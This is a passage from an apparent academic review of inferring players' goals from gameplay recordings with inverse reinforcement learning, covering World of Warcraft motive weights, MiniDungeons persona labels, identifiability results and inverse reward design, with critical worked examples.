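People in the public goods games made one decision per round. Video game players can do many things for many reasons, so researchers have to simplify much more to infer their goals. Two studies have done this in some depth, one for *World of Warcraft* and one for *MiniDungeons 2*. In both, the researchers chose a short list of goals and measured how well each one fitted the recordings, so neither study could have discovered a goal that wasn't on the list.

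### Five motives in World of Warcraft

In *World of Warcraft*, players fight monsters and complete quests to raise a character's level, and many join guilds, lasting clubs of players. *Beyond Winning and Losing* (Wang, Sun and Zheng, 2018) used a log of more than 70,000 users of one server, recorded every ten minutes for about three years, ending in January 2009. The log gives each character's current zone of the game world and facts such as its level, class (roughly, its profession) and guild, but not what the player did inside the zone.

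Wang and colleagues treated each choice of zone, including staying put, as an action. They took five of the ten motives from Yee's survey, defined a measure for each, and inferred how much weight players gave the motives.

| Motive | How the researchers measured it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Speed of gaining levels, compared with the average | 0.40 |
| Relationship | Time in the current guild | 0.21 |
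| Teamwork | Recent visits to zones that involve teamwork, such as dungeons and battlegrounds | 0.16 |
| Escapism | Length of the session, and days in a row with a login | 0.12 |
| Competition | Visits to battlegrounds and arenas, where players fight one another | 0.10 |

The calculation has two stages. In the first, a neural network for each motive estimates the value Q of every possible move, meaning the total reward a player could expect after that move if they cared only about that motive. The networks learn these values from the log alone, which is a big practical advantage because nobody outside the company could run a copy of the game to test alternatives.

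The second stage finds the weights φ (phi) by *linear programming*, a standard way to minimise a sum under linear constraints. For every recorded move a and every move b that the player could have made instead, it requires

φ₁Q₁(a) + … + φ₅Q₅(a) ≥ φ₁Q₁(b) + … + φ₅Q₅(b) − ξ

where ξ (xi) is a shortfall that can't be negative. If players always chose the best move, every ξ could be zero. They don't, so the program looks for the weights that make the shortfalls add up to as little as possible. No weight may be negative, and together they must come to at least one, since otherwise setting them all to zero would satisfy every constraint.

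The weights Wang and colleagues report, such as 40% for advancement and 21% for relationship, don't measure how many people want each thing. Their interpretation of the weights as the make-up of the average player's motivation therefore calls for caution. Suppose a quest area is worth 10 for advancement and 2 for teamwork, a dungeon is worth 6 and 8, and no other motive matters. Anyone who picks the quest area must put a weight of at least 0.6 on advancement, and anyone who picks the dungeon must put at most 0.6 on it. If the recordings contain both choices, a weight of exactly 0.6 makes the two zones equally good and brings every shortfall to zero, whether 90 players in 100 chose the quest area or only 10 did. The full dataset has many different choices, so the number of players who made each one does affect the weights, though it doesn't turn them into shares of players.

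The weights also depend on units. In the example, doubling the numbers for advancement lowers its weight from 0.6 to 0.43, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Relationship is defined only as proportional to time in the guild, and a different constant would give a different weight.

Another problem with the weight on relationship is that time in a guild goes up whichever zone a player visits, so this motive may barely distinguish one move from another. A motive like that can never produce much of a shortfall, so the program can easily give it weight. Some of the 21% may therefore have little to do with how players feel about their guilds.

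### Differences between groups, and a new expansion

Wang and colleagues also fitted separate weights for different groups of players. Characters below level 50 had a much higher weight on advancement than those at level 50 and above. Warriors had a higher weight on advancement, and Priests, who heal and strengthen their teammates, had a higher weight on relationship. Guild members had higher weights on teamwork and relationship than players without a guild.

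These findings agree with earlier descriptions of the game, which is mildly reassuring. But guild members are almost certain to differ from other players on "relationship" when it is defined as time in a guild. And a Priest may spend a lot of time with other people because teams want healers.

The weights on advancement and competition rose sharply around November 2008, when the expansion *Wrath of the Lich King* came out. It raised the maximum level from 70 to 80, so players at the old limit could advance again, and added a new class, which led others to start second characters. Wang and colleagues think competition rose because people wanted to practise with their new characters against human opponents.

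They present this as a way to measure how a redesign affects motivation. It does seem to measure an effect on behaviour, but it is less clear whether motivation changed. A player at level 70 in October 2008 had no levels left to gain, even if they wanted more. If the expansion simply gave people an opportunity they had been waiting for, the weight on advancement would jump even though their wishes stayed the same. The weights also have to add up to one, so the fall in the weight on teamwork each time advancement rose isn't very informative.

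### Predicting the next zone

The best evidence for the five motives is that they help predict which zones players go to. A player can choose from a few zones or more than a hundred, depending on the character's level.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Five motives with the fitted weights | 56.5% |
| Five motives with slightly altered weights | 52.5% |
| Values learned directly from the players' choices, without motives | 47.2% |
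| Advancement alone | 45.9% |
| Copying players' choices with a simpler classifier | 31.0% |
| Five motives, with a linear model in place of the neural networks | 29.5% |

Adding four motives to advancement improved the predictions by about 11 percentage points, so it is fair to conclude that these players weren't just levelling up as fast as they could. But replacing the neural networks with a linear model made the predictions 27 points worse, which suggests that the networks contributed more than the motives did. A neural network trained to copy the players would have been a better baseline than the simple classifier. It would also help to know how often players stay in the same zone, since always predicting that they stay might be quite accurate at ten-minute intervals.

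Even much better predictions wouldn't establish players' motives. Someone who visits a dungeon every evening may enjoy teamwork, want the treasure, or have friends who insist on going. Wang and colleagues similarly acknowledge that they can't distinguish a player who likes repeating quests from one who doesn't know a faster way to gain levels.

A second paper by Wang, Sun and Zheng (2019), also titled *Beyond Winning and Losing*, drops the assumption that everybody maximises one weighted total. The revised method assumes only that a player's choice isn't *dominated*, meaning that no alternative is at least as good for every motive and better for at least one. In the example, neither the quest area nor the dungeon dominates the other, so both are acceptable choices.

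This assumption is more believable, but it rules out very little. If two zones differed at random on five unrelated motives, a given zone would be worse on all five only 1 time in 32. The paper therefore still needs weights, and it relies on a theorem that every undominated way of playing is best for some set of weights. The new linear program looks for weights under which the recorded moves beat the alternatives by as much as possible, with a penalty for shortfalls. This makes it less likely to favour a motive that never distinguishes between moves. The differences between levels, between Warriors and Priests, and between guild members and others were in the same direction as before.

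### Comparing people with artificial players

Unlike the *World of Warcraft* players, the MiniDungeons 2 players in *Predicting Personas Using Mechanic Frequencies and Game State Traces* (Green, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022) were asked what they wanted, and their answers were awkward.

The study used three procedural personas: the Runner, the Treasure Collector and the Monster Killer, which tries to kill every monster before leaving. Holmgård and colleagues say they chose these personas from "design experience and intuition". Green and colleagues used five levels, four of which had a fairly clear route for each persona. One level, for example, had a direct path down the middle, with treasure on the right and monsters on the left.

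The researchers recruited players through tweets and academic mailing lists; 205 people filled in a questionnaire and played, and another 158 only played. They used 565 recordings for training and 293 for testing.

To label a recording, they measured its *action agreement* with each persona. A program replays the recording, and before each move it gives each persona one second to choose a move from the same position. If a persona chooses the same move as the player on more than half of the moves, the recording gets that persona's label, so a recording can have several labels or none.

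| Labels | Recordings | Average steps | Average treasures | Average kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 21 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Runner | 144 | 18 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Treasure Collector | 64 | 74 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Monster Killer | 2 | 93 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Runner and Treasure Collector | 76 | 37 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Runner and Monster Killer | 56 | 15 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Treasure Collector and Monster Killer | 24 | 113 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
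| All three | 117 | 44 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

Some of these labels clearly reflect how people played. Players in recordings labeled only Treasure Collector picked up about twelve times as much treasure as those in recordings labeled only Runner. In the 24 recordings that match both the Treasure Collector and the Monster Killer, players nearly cleared the level, which had five or six monsters and six to nine treasures. These players were probably completionists. Holmgård and colleagues had a Completionist persona, but Green and colleagues didn't include it.

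The Monster Killer label is much less convincing. Only two recordings have just this label. Green and colleagues suggest that players who match both the Runner and the Monster Killer kill monsters and ignore the treasure, but these players killed no more monsters than those who matched only the Runner.

The 117 recordings with all three labels can also be explained without assuming that any player had three goals. Suppose a run has 40 moves, and 24 of them are along corridors where the only sensible move is to keep going. Anyone who plays sensibly will agree with all three personas on those 24 moves, or 60% of the run. That is enough to get all three labels, whatever they do on the other 16 moves, which are the ones that could reveal their goals.

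Action agreement can also miss a player's goal. In an open room with the exit ten squares up and ten squares to the right, the Runner persona goes up first, as it always does when both directions are equally good. A player who goes right first disagrees with the persona on the first ten moves and agrees on the last ten. Because exactly half the moves agree, the recording doesn't get the Runner label, even though the player took the shortest possible route. Green and colleagues think the 82 unlabelled recordings may point to a fourth persona. But on average those recordings are short and contain little treasure, so some may also come from runners who took a different route of the same length.

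### What the players said about themselves

Before playing, participants rated nine statements about their gaming habits, three for each persona, from "never" to "always". One example was "I enjoy battling enemies". Most people gave themselves high ratings for everything. With a cut-off at the middle of the scale, more than 70% of the recordings would have had all three labels, so Green and colleagues gave a participant a label only if their rating was above the average for that persona. Even then, most recordings had either all three labels or none.

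They then checked how often the two kinds of label agreed, either that a persona applied or that it didn't. The last column below gives the agreement we would expect if the questionnaire answers were unrelated to the moves. For the Runner, 70% of recordings had the label from their moves and 42% from the questionnaire, so unrelated labels would agree about 47% of the time (0.70 × 0.42 + 0.30 × 0.58).

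| Persona | Label from moves | Label from questionnaire | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 70% | 42% | 47.3% | 47% |
| Treasure Collector | 50% | 49% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Monster Killer | 35% | 51% | 50.4% | 50% |

Players' descriptions of themselves weakly predicted whether they would collect treasure and were almost useless for predicting whether they would run or fight.

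Green and colleagues conclude that people may be poor judges of their own play, and that the result shows the value of defining personas by computation. The first conclusion may be right, but the second doesn't follow, because a disagreement between two measures doesn't show which is wrong, and action agreement also has serious faults. The questionnaire also asked about games in general, while the recordings came from a game that was probably new to most participants. Somebody who searches every corner of a 60-hour role-playing game may not bother in a small dungeon they are playing for a study. A fairer test would ask people after each level what they had been trying to do.

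Green and colleagues also mention that players might change their goals as they play. Ariyurek, Surer and Betin-Can (2021), in *Playtesting*, propose artificial players that can do this. A "developing persona" has a series of goals with a condition for moving to the next, so it might kill monsters until its health falls below 20% and then head for the exit. Comparing the unlabelled recordings with such personas might explain some of them. However, a designer has to write the conditions, and with enough of them a persona could match almost any player.

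### Training a classifier on each kind of label

Action agreement took about 40 seconds per recording, so 10,000 recordings would take four and a half days. Green and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to predict the labels directly. One type received counts of 17 kinds of event, such as treasures collected and javelins thrown. The other received the sequence of squares immediately around the hero. They trained each type on human recordings labeled by action agreement, on human recordings labeled from the questionnaire, and on 1,500 runs by the personas.

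| Source of the training labels | Accuracy using event counts | Accuracy using the hero's surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the personas' moves | 70.0% | 72.6% |
| Players' descriptions of themselves | 25.9% | 18.7% |
| Known goals of artificial players | 4.8% | 18.6% |

The test recordings all had labels from action agreement, so the classifiers trained on the questionnaire were tested on labels they hadn't been trained to predict. Those classifiers scored 36% and 48% on recordings held back from the training set. These scores are still poor, since always guessing the most common answer would score about 31%, but they measure more fairly how well play predicts what people say about themselves.

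The failure of the classifiers trained on artificial players is more worrying for this field. Each artificial player had a single goal and made a quarter of its moves at random for variety, but only 210 of the 565 human training recordings had exactly one label. Most successful tests of multi-intention IRL have also used demonstrations from artificial experts with one goal each, so those tests may be a poor guide to how the methods will perform on people.

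### Students and Twitter users

Outside games, researchers have applied multi-intention IRL itself to people, without fixing the goals beforehand. In *Student Subtyping via EM-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the EM method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues to group 127 students, who each spent about two hours with a program that teaches probability. At each step, a student could work out the answer or have the program show it. The researchers increased the number of groups one at a time until a group came out empty or the fit barely improved, and ended up with three.

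| Group | Students | Hours spent | Steps they chose to solve themselves | Score before | Normalised gain on similar problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Learning-oriented" | 50 | 2.52 | 88% | 74 | 56% |
| "Efficient-oriented" | 64 | 2.18 | 85% | 76 | 44% |
| "No learning" | 13 | 2.10 | 77% | 82 | −21% |

Yang and colleagues had already tested the method on three simulated tasks, where it sorted 96% to 100% of the recordings correctly. They had no true labels for the students, so they compared the groups' test results. This is a better check than most studies have, because the final test came after the recordings and wasn't used in the sorting. The groups differed significantly in both learning and time. Three simpler clustering methods fitted the students' choices less well.

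The evidence doesn't fully support the names of the groups. A student who finishes 20 minutes sooner may want to save time, or may just be quick. The "no learning" group has only 13 members, and they started with the highest scores. Normalised gain divides the change in a student's score by the room for improvement, so someone who drops from 95 to 85 gets −200%. A few good students who happened to do badly that day could therefore produce a group that seems to have learned nothing.

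Islam has since tested a related method in a real classroom, though with one policy for all students. The program learned from earlier students' choices, let new students make their own, and intervened only when a choice differed from its policy. The new students did significantly better on the final test than students whose program chose the format of each problem without adapting to them. A policy learned from people's choices can evidently be useful even if nobody has established what those people wanted.

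Researchers studied why people repost messages on Twitter. They collected about 468,000 posts from some 5,800 accounts over three months and chose to divide the users into three groups. One group often reposted popular messages, and another rarely reposted anything. The third reposted popular messages but followed few other accounts. When the researchers looked up the accounts in the third group, they found mostly companies, bots and other commercial users, which is good independent evidence that the groups differed in purpose. But they had no record of which messages each user had seen, so they assumed that a user had a 1% chance of seeing each message from an account they followed. Some of the messages that users seemed to reject may never have reached them.

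### Newer studies

Recent work has moved towards modelling individual players. *Scouting By Reward* (2026) learns a separate reward for each of several professional esports players, then uses these rewards to find promising candidates who play in a similar style. This avoids pooling people with different goals. However, because the method is adversarial, a high "reward" means only that a candidate's play resembles the professional's. The two may still have different goals, though this may not matter to a scout.

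Other researchers start with rewards and then try to match them to people. *UBCL* (2025) describes an earlier system, CARI, that produced many styles of play without human recordings. Nothing linked the numbers in its reward function to human play, so reproducing a particular person's style was hard. CARI's successor, CARMI, uses human recordings as a reference.

The largest recent study of human play, by Hausladen and colleagues on public goods games, also shows that people fit only loosely into groups. Before inferring any intentions, the researchers clustered players by the shape of their contributions over time, using a method that can match two people who make the same change in different rounds. In the ten-round games, this method grouped together players who gave generously and then abruptly stopped. A round-by-round comparison had split these players across several clusters. The six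 clusters stayed much the same when the researchers repeated the analysis on random subsets of the players. But the clusters accounted for only 29.5% of the variation in how people played, and 26.9% of the players were closer to another cluster than to their own.

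## Is it a different goal or poor play?

Someone whose play fits none of the usual groups may have an unusual goal, or may just be bad at pursuing an ordinary one. Suppose that on the three-route level (A has 10 steps and no treasure, B has 25 steps and three treasures, C has 40 steps and six), a player takes route B. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The player is a weigher, who thinks a treasure is worth five steps. All three routes are then equally good, and this time they picked B.
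- The player is a collector, who wanted all six treasures but overlooked half of them.
- The player is a runner, who wanted the fastest exit but took a wrong turn and picked up three treasures on the way.

All three explanations can make the run equally probable. The weigher takes each route a third of the time. Suppose the collector is equally likely to notice none, half or all of the treasure, and the runner is equally likely to take no wrong turn, one or two, with three treasures along each wrong turn. Then the collector and the runner also take each route a third of the time, so even a million runs on this level can't show which explanation is right.

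The difference matters when deciding how to help a player. A treasure map would help the collector and signs to the exit would help the runner, but the weigher needs neither.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Perfect play can also fit more than one goal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. These are the functions for which, in every state, no other action has a higher expected return than the one the policy chooses. A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because all actions are then equally good. If a player always takes route B, a reward of one point for taking route B also meets it.

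This analysis assumes an optimal player, a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the state. Researchers often choose the possible reward that makes the player's action better than the second-best action by the largest margin, a rule that Martin presents in a university lecture as a heuristic. This rule excludes a reward of zero in every state, but the recordings give no reason to think that the player's preferences are that strong.

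Noisy choices reveal more, because the frequency of the second-best action shows how close it comes to the best. But they reveal only the product of β and the reward, so a player who cares a little about treasure and chooses carefully can look the same as one who cares a lot and chooses carelessly. On the three-route level, let w be the value of a treasure and c the penalty for a step, and suppose the recordings show that β(3w − 15c) is 1. Even if β is known to be 1, a treasure might be worth a third of a point with no penalty for steps, or 2 points with a penalty of a third of a point per step.

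However, this kind of noise can't reverse a preference. As long as β is positive, a runner will never take C more often than A in the long run. If a player does, we can explain them as a runner only by assuming systematic mistakes, such as always misreading the same sign.

Knowing β still leaves a lot open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that a reward f fits a noisy policy π exactly when

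f(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v in the next state)

for some function v, and that any v will do. Here v(s) is the value of being in state s, including everything the player expects from then on. In a level with 100 states and four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent ones, because the four probabilities in each state add up to one, so 100 numbers are free. In practical terms, somebody who walks up to a chest may want the chest or may want to get to the door behind it.

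Cao and colleagues also showed that we can work out a player's reward up to an added constant if we see the player pursue it in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates. But the proof assumes that we know β and the exact policy, and that the player departs from perfect play only in the random way the model describes. For players who make no errors, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also recommends observing several environments, which leaves only the scale of the reward and a constant undetermined.

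A unique answer isn't always necessary. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) counts data as good enough for a task if any two rewards that fit the data equally well also give the same result for that task. The weigher, the collector and the runner all open three treasures on average on the original level, so a designer doesn't need to tell them apart to predict that total, but does need to in order to predict play on a new level. The paper's results also take the form of the player's planning as given, so they describe how much doubt remains about the goal once we have settled how people turn goals into actions.

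### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Any reward can then explain any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce that behaviour.

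The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. By this measure, several absurd explanations do very well. For someone who always takes route B, they include the following:

- The player wants nothing, and their planner is "take route B".
- The player wants only to make the next move along route B, and always makes the move they want most.
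- The player hates making the next move along route B, and always makes the move they hate most.

Every explanation must contain enough information to produce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The absurd explanations add only a few instructions to that description, so they are all close to the minimum length. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the player has the opposite goal and pursues it as badly as possible.

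The proof assumes that we know the player's entire policy and that the programming language can express simple operations, such as reversing a goal, in a few instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They argue that human biases take a lot of information to describe, that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple formula for separating goals from errors.

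A good objection to the conjecture is that even if the sensible explanation is very complicated, there may be no simpler way to produce the same behaviour. People who have goals and make plans may behave in ways that are easiest to describe in terms of goals and plans. The absurd explanations would then have to include that description and add a little to it, making them slightly longer than the sensible one.

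This objection is weaker against the mirror image. Under the usual simplicity rule, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's initial probability, so if the mirror image took ten more bits, it would start about 1,000 times less probable. But that depends on using a language where "choose the best" is shorter than "choose the worst". In a language with the opposite convention, the same rule would favour the mirror image, and we can't learn from recordings of play which language to use. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that penalising slow programs doesn't help either, since the planner that just outputs "take route B" runs as fast as any.

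They conclude that we need assumptions about people that we can't learn from behaviour alone. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker and calls Bob's bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that his are. We might learn more by watching her when she knows what Bob holds, but even then we would be assuming that she isn't trying to fail.

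Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well rewards can be inferred under such assumptions. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator on 14-by-14 grids. Some planned perfectly, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half the demonstrators also made random errors. The researchers inferred rewards in several ways and measured what share of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

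| Assumption about the demonstrator | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Makes only random errors | 79.7% |
| Always plans in the same unknown way, with known goals in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Always plans in the same unknown way, which is close to perfect | 86.4% |
| Always plans in the same unknown way, with no further assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The method was useful when the researchers assumed either that people are fairly competent or that some of their goals are known. Its flexibility came from a neural network that could only approximate planning, which made it less accurate than an exact planner when the demonstrator was perfect. The exact planner reached 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the method that knew some of the goals. But the exact planner got only 8.7%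 when the same demonstrator made random errors. No people took part, so we don't know whether real players' mistakes are regular enough for this to work.

### When beginners look like a separate group

Mixture models make the problem worse because they sort players into groups by behavior, and researchers then interpret the groups as goals. Suppose 100 players are all collectors. Sixty are experienced and take routes A, B and C about 1%, 9% and 90% of the time. The other 40 are beginners who miss so much treasure that they take each route a third of the time.

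A mixture with two rewards can fit both groups perfectly. The first reward has a slope of 2.3 (the gain from A to B, and again from B to C), and the second has a slope of zero. With ten runs from each player, the typical odds in favour of the correct group are more than 1,000 to 1. But a researcher who reads the second reward as a goal will report that 40% of players think a treasure is worth exactly five steps, when none do. A model with one shared reward and two values of β fits just as well, because the fit depends only on the product of β and the reward.

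Some of the groups in earlier studies may be of this kind. Wang and colleagues suggest modelling players' skill to deal with this problem in *World of Warcraft*.

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this for behaviour cloning. Their method needs to know who made each recording but not how good anyone is. It assumes that a demonstrator with skill ρ, between 0 and 1, chooses action a with probability

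ρ × π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions)

where π\* is the best policy, which everyone shares. An expert follows π\*, and a complete novice chooses at random. The method estimates π\* and everyone's skill together, and in its fuller form, skill can vary from one situation to another.

The researchers tried the method on chess endgames from the website Lichess, with players divided into five groups by rating. Average estimated skill rose with each group, from 0.9207 in the lowest to 0.9329 in the highest, although the top two differed by only 0.0001. They also tried it on recordings of six people using a robot arm to put a nut on a rod. With data from the two worst operators, the learner succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 39.3% for a strong cloning method that ignored skill. With data from all six, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time.

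Chess and the robot task are favourable cases, because nearly everyone is trying to do the same thing. If most players in a dungeon are collectors, π\* will head for treasure. Suppose a runner can move towards either the treasure or the exit at each step, and chooses the exit 80% of the time. The highest probability this model can give that choice is 50%, with a skill of zero, so it will classify a competent runner as a complete novice.

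The estimates can be ambiguous even when everyone shares a goal. Someone who goes for treasure on 70% of such choices might have a skill of 0.4 and a best policy of always taking it (0.4 + 0.3), or a skill of 0.8 and a best policy of taking it 75% of the time (0.6 + 0.1). Beliaev and colleagues proved that comparing many players across related situations can resolve this ambiguity, but only if the method is given the skills each situation requires.

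A later paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024), gives each person a separate bias as well as a separate β. Person i acts on the weights βᵢ(θ + εᵢ), where θ is the true reward and εᵢ is that person's error about it. This could represent runners and collectors, but it would treat their different goals as errors about a single correct reward. The recordings determine only the combined weights, and Beliaev and Pedarsani note that other values of θ can fit the recordings as well as the true one does. The assumption of a shared ideal is still common. For example, *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) estimates each demonstrator's overall skill and scores individual actions, but assumes that everybody has the same optimal policy.

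Another approach is to state beforehand how far each player may fall short of their best. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* and keep every reward consistent with these limits. Suppose each step loses one point and a treasure is worth v. The three routes are then worth −10, 3v − 25 and 6v − 40. If the player on route B is at most 5 points short of their best, v must be between 3.3 and 6.7. If they may be up to 15 points short, v can be anything from 0 to 10, and the lost runner is again a possible explanation.

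Adding demonstrators can only narrow the range, and Kim and colleagues proved that it can lead to the right set of rewards even if nobody plays perfectly. They also constructed cases in which methods based on likelihoods or rankings stay wrong by a fixed amount, while their own method gets as close as we like to the right answer. But their method requires that the limits be true and that everyone share the same reward. If we treat the runner and the collector as perfect players with the same reward, the runner's choice of A means that v is at most 5, and the collector's choice of C means that it is at least 5. A treasure would then be worth exactly five steps, the same misleading answer that pooling gave.

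### A second level for the route B player

We can test the three explanations with a level that changes how far the player must detour for treasure and makes mistakes unlikely. Suppose the player starts in an open room and can see the exit and two treasures. Taking the near treasure adds 2 steps, and taking the far one adds 10. The weigher should take only the near treasure, the collector should take both, and the runner should take neither. Suppose each of them still makes the wrong choice about each treasure 10% of the time.

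| Player | Takes neither | Near only | Far only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigher | 9% | 81% | 1% | 9% |
| Collector | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% |
| Runner | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |

If the three explanations start out equally likely and the player takes only the near treasure, the probability that they are a weigher is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09), or 82%. If they do the same on a second run, it rises to 98%. We can then use more levels to measure how much the player values treasure. A player who reliably accepts a detour of 4 steps but refuses one of 6 probably values a treasure at about 5 steps.

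The test depends on the room being easy, because changing the costs isn't enough if players can make the same mistakes in the new level. Suppose the collector still overlooks treasure and the runner still gets lost, so that each has a one-in-three chance of taking only the near treasure. After one such run, the probability that the player is a weigher is only 55%. If the collector and the runner are also equally likely to take both treasures, a run that includes both is evidence against the weigher but doesn't help distinguish the other two.

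The second level doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann either. Someone could still insist that the player is a runner who gets lost in a different, very particular way in every room. We reject that explanation because we assume that people plan in much the same way on similar levels. Shah and colleagues also make this assumption, but they call it strong because people may have special rules of thumb for particular tasks.

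Mistakes can also be informative if we understand them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole with rewards on the other side. A rational person stays away whichever reward they prefer, so we can't infer their preference from their behaviour, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Similarly, a player in a dungeon who overestimates their chances against monsters may show us which guarded treasure they want most, as long as we know they are overconfident.

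### Practice, instructions and payment

Repeated play on the same level can help because people usually get better at what they are trying to do. With practice, a collector should move from route B to C and a runner from B to A, while a weigher has no reason to settle on either. Suppose a player's five runs are B, B, C, C and C. A weigher would produce this sequence with probability (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. For a collector who learns the level in two runs and then takes C 90% of the time, the probability is (1/3)² × 0.9³, or 8.1%, about 20 times as high. Practice can also change what people want, though. A player who has found all the treasure once may start racing because there is nothing left to collect.

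A researcher could also tell the player what to look out for. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people first give demonstrations without guidance. The system identifies features of the task that the demonstrations leave unclear, asks the person to attend to them, and collects new demonstrations. The method assumes the person's reward stays the same but their choices now reflect those features more reliably. If we told the route B player to watch for treasure, a collector who had overlooked some should pick up more, and a weigher should play much as before. But players may take the hint as an instruction to collect treasure, which would change their goal.

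When players state a goal, as speedrunners do by choosing a category, we can judge their skill against it, although players' descriptions of themselves were a poor guide to their moves in MiniDungeons 2. Researchers would have more control if they paid the player for every treasure in ten practice levels and counted how often the player missed half of it. They could then stop paying and see what the player does on the three-route level. If the player missed half the treasure in seven of the ten paid levels, a collector with that record would take route B about 70% of the time, compared with 33% for a weigher, so a run on B would favour the collector by about 2 to 1. If the player missed half only once, the same run would favour the weigher by about 3 to 1.

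This is a small version of the third row in Shah and colleagues' table, where a person's known goals in some tasks are used to infer how they plan in others. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) likewise estimates β first and then infers the reward, using simulated feedback with biases such as short-sightedness and optimism. With real players, the calculation depends on their being equally careful with and without pay. They may search harder when every treasure is worth money. Their paid record would then overstate their skill in ordinary play, and we would be too quick to conclude that they didn't want a treasure they missed.

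## Which of the recovered goals is the designer's?

Suppose a mixture model recovers every player's goal without error. A hundred people have played the three-route level, where A takes 10 steps and has no treasure, B takes 25 and has three, and C takes 40 and has six. The game gives one point per treasure, and the designer built the level for treasure hunting. The model finds that 70 players wanted the fastest exit and 30 wanted all the treasure. It returns two reward functions and the share of players with each, but nothing in this output marks either one as the designer's.

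Choosing the larger group gives the wrong answer here. An artificial player built on the runners' reward would take route A every time and finish with a score of zero.

More recordings wouldn't help the researcher identify the designer's goal. If two designers released exactly the same level, one hoping for treasure hunts and the other for races, the same 100 people would play both releases in the same way and produce identical recordings. The recordings are therefore equally probable under either goal, so by Bayes' rule they don't change how likely the researcher should think each goal is.

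The number of players pursuing each goal is evidence of the designer's intent only if we assume that designers influence players. Suppose each player independently has a 60% chance of adopting the intended goal and a 40% chance of adopting the other. A split of 70 to 30 then favours speed by (0.6/0.4)⁴⁰, or about 11 million to one. That is far too much confidence to get from such a mild assumption, and it comes from treating the players' choices as independent. All 70 runners saw the same easy path to the exit, so one badly placed door could explain why they all ran.

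The intended goal may also be missing from the recordings. A designer might hope that people will sneak past the monsters, but if no player notices that sneaking is possible, no method can recover that goal from their play. Or the designer may welcome several goals, as the makers of MiniDungeons did. It is therefore better to ask whether the designer would welcome each recovered goal. Two goals allow four possible answers (treasure only, speed only, both or neither), and five goals allow 32. Choosing among them requires evidence about the designer.

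### The score as a clue

The score is evidence of the designer's goal because the designer wrote it, but a score that works well in the levels the designer tried may work badly in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as the definition of it. The paper assumes that designers tend to choose a score that leads to what they really consider good play in the environment they have in mind.

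Let w be the weights in the designer's real goal. For any score s, let φ(s) be the average counts, such as steps and treasures, that a player pursuing s would produce in the levels the designer tested. The probability that the designer chooses s is then

P(s | w) = exp(β × w · φ(s)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w · φ) over all the scores the designer could have chosen. This is the same rule of imperfect choice that IRL applies to players, except that the designer is now the one choosing, and β measures how good they are at writing scores. *Inverse reward design* (IRD) means working backwards from the score to the goal, by multiplying P(s | w) by the prior probability of w.

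For example, suppose the designer considered only two scores, one point per treasure or minus one point per step, and chose the treasure score. The designer values each step at −0.1 whether they want treasure or speed, but values each treasure at 1 if they want treasure and 0 if they want speed. We set β to 1.

If the designer tested only corridors where the treasure lies on the way to the exit, both scores lead a sensible player along the same path, so either designer could have picked either score. If the designer tested the three-route level, the treasure score leads to route C and the step score to route A. Both designers value A at −1, but the first values C at 2 and the second values it at −4, so the first would pick the treasure score and the second the step score.

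| Levels the designer tested | Chance of choosing the treasure score, if they want treasure | Chance of choosing it, if they want speed | Odds on wanting treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors with treasure on the way | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| The three-route level | 95% | 5% | 20 to 1 |

The same score is worthless as evidence in the first case and fairly strong evidence in the second. If a designer tested only corridors and then released a level with side rooms, we couldn't conclude from the score that they wanted anyone to visit those rooms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the looping racing boat is such a case. Points and winning may go together in the situations a designer considers, until somebody finds a way to score points without winning.

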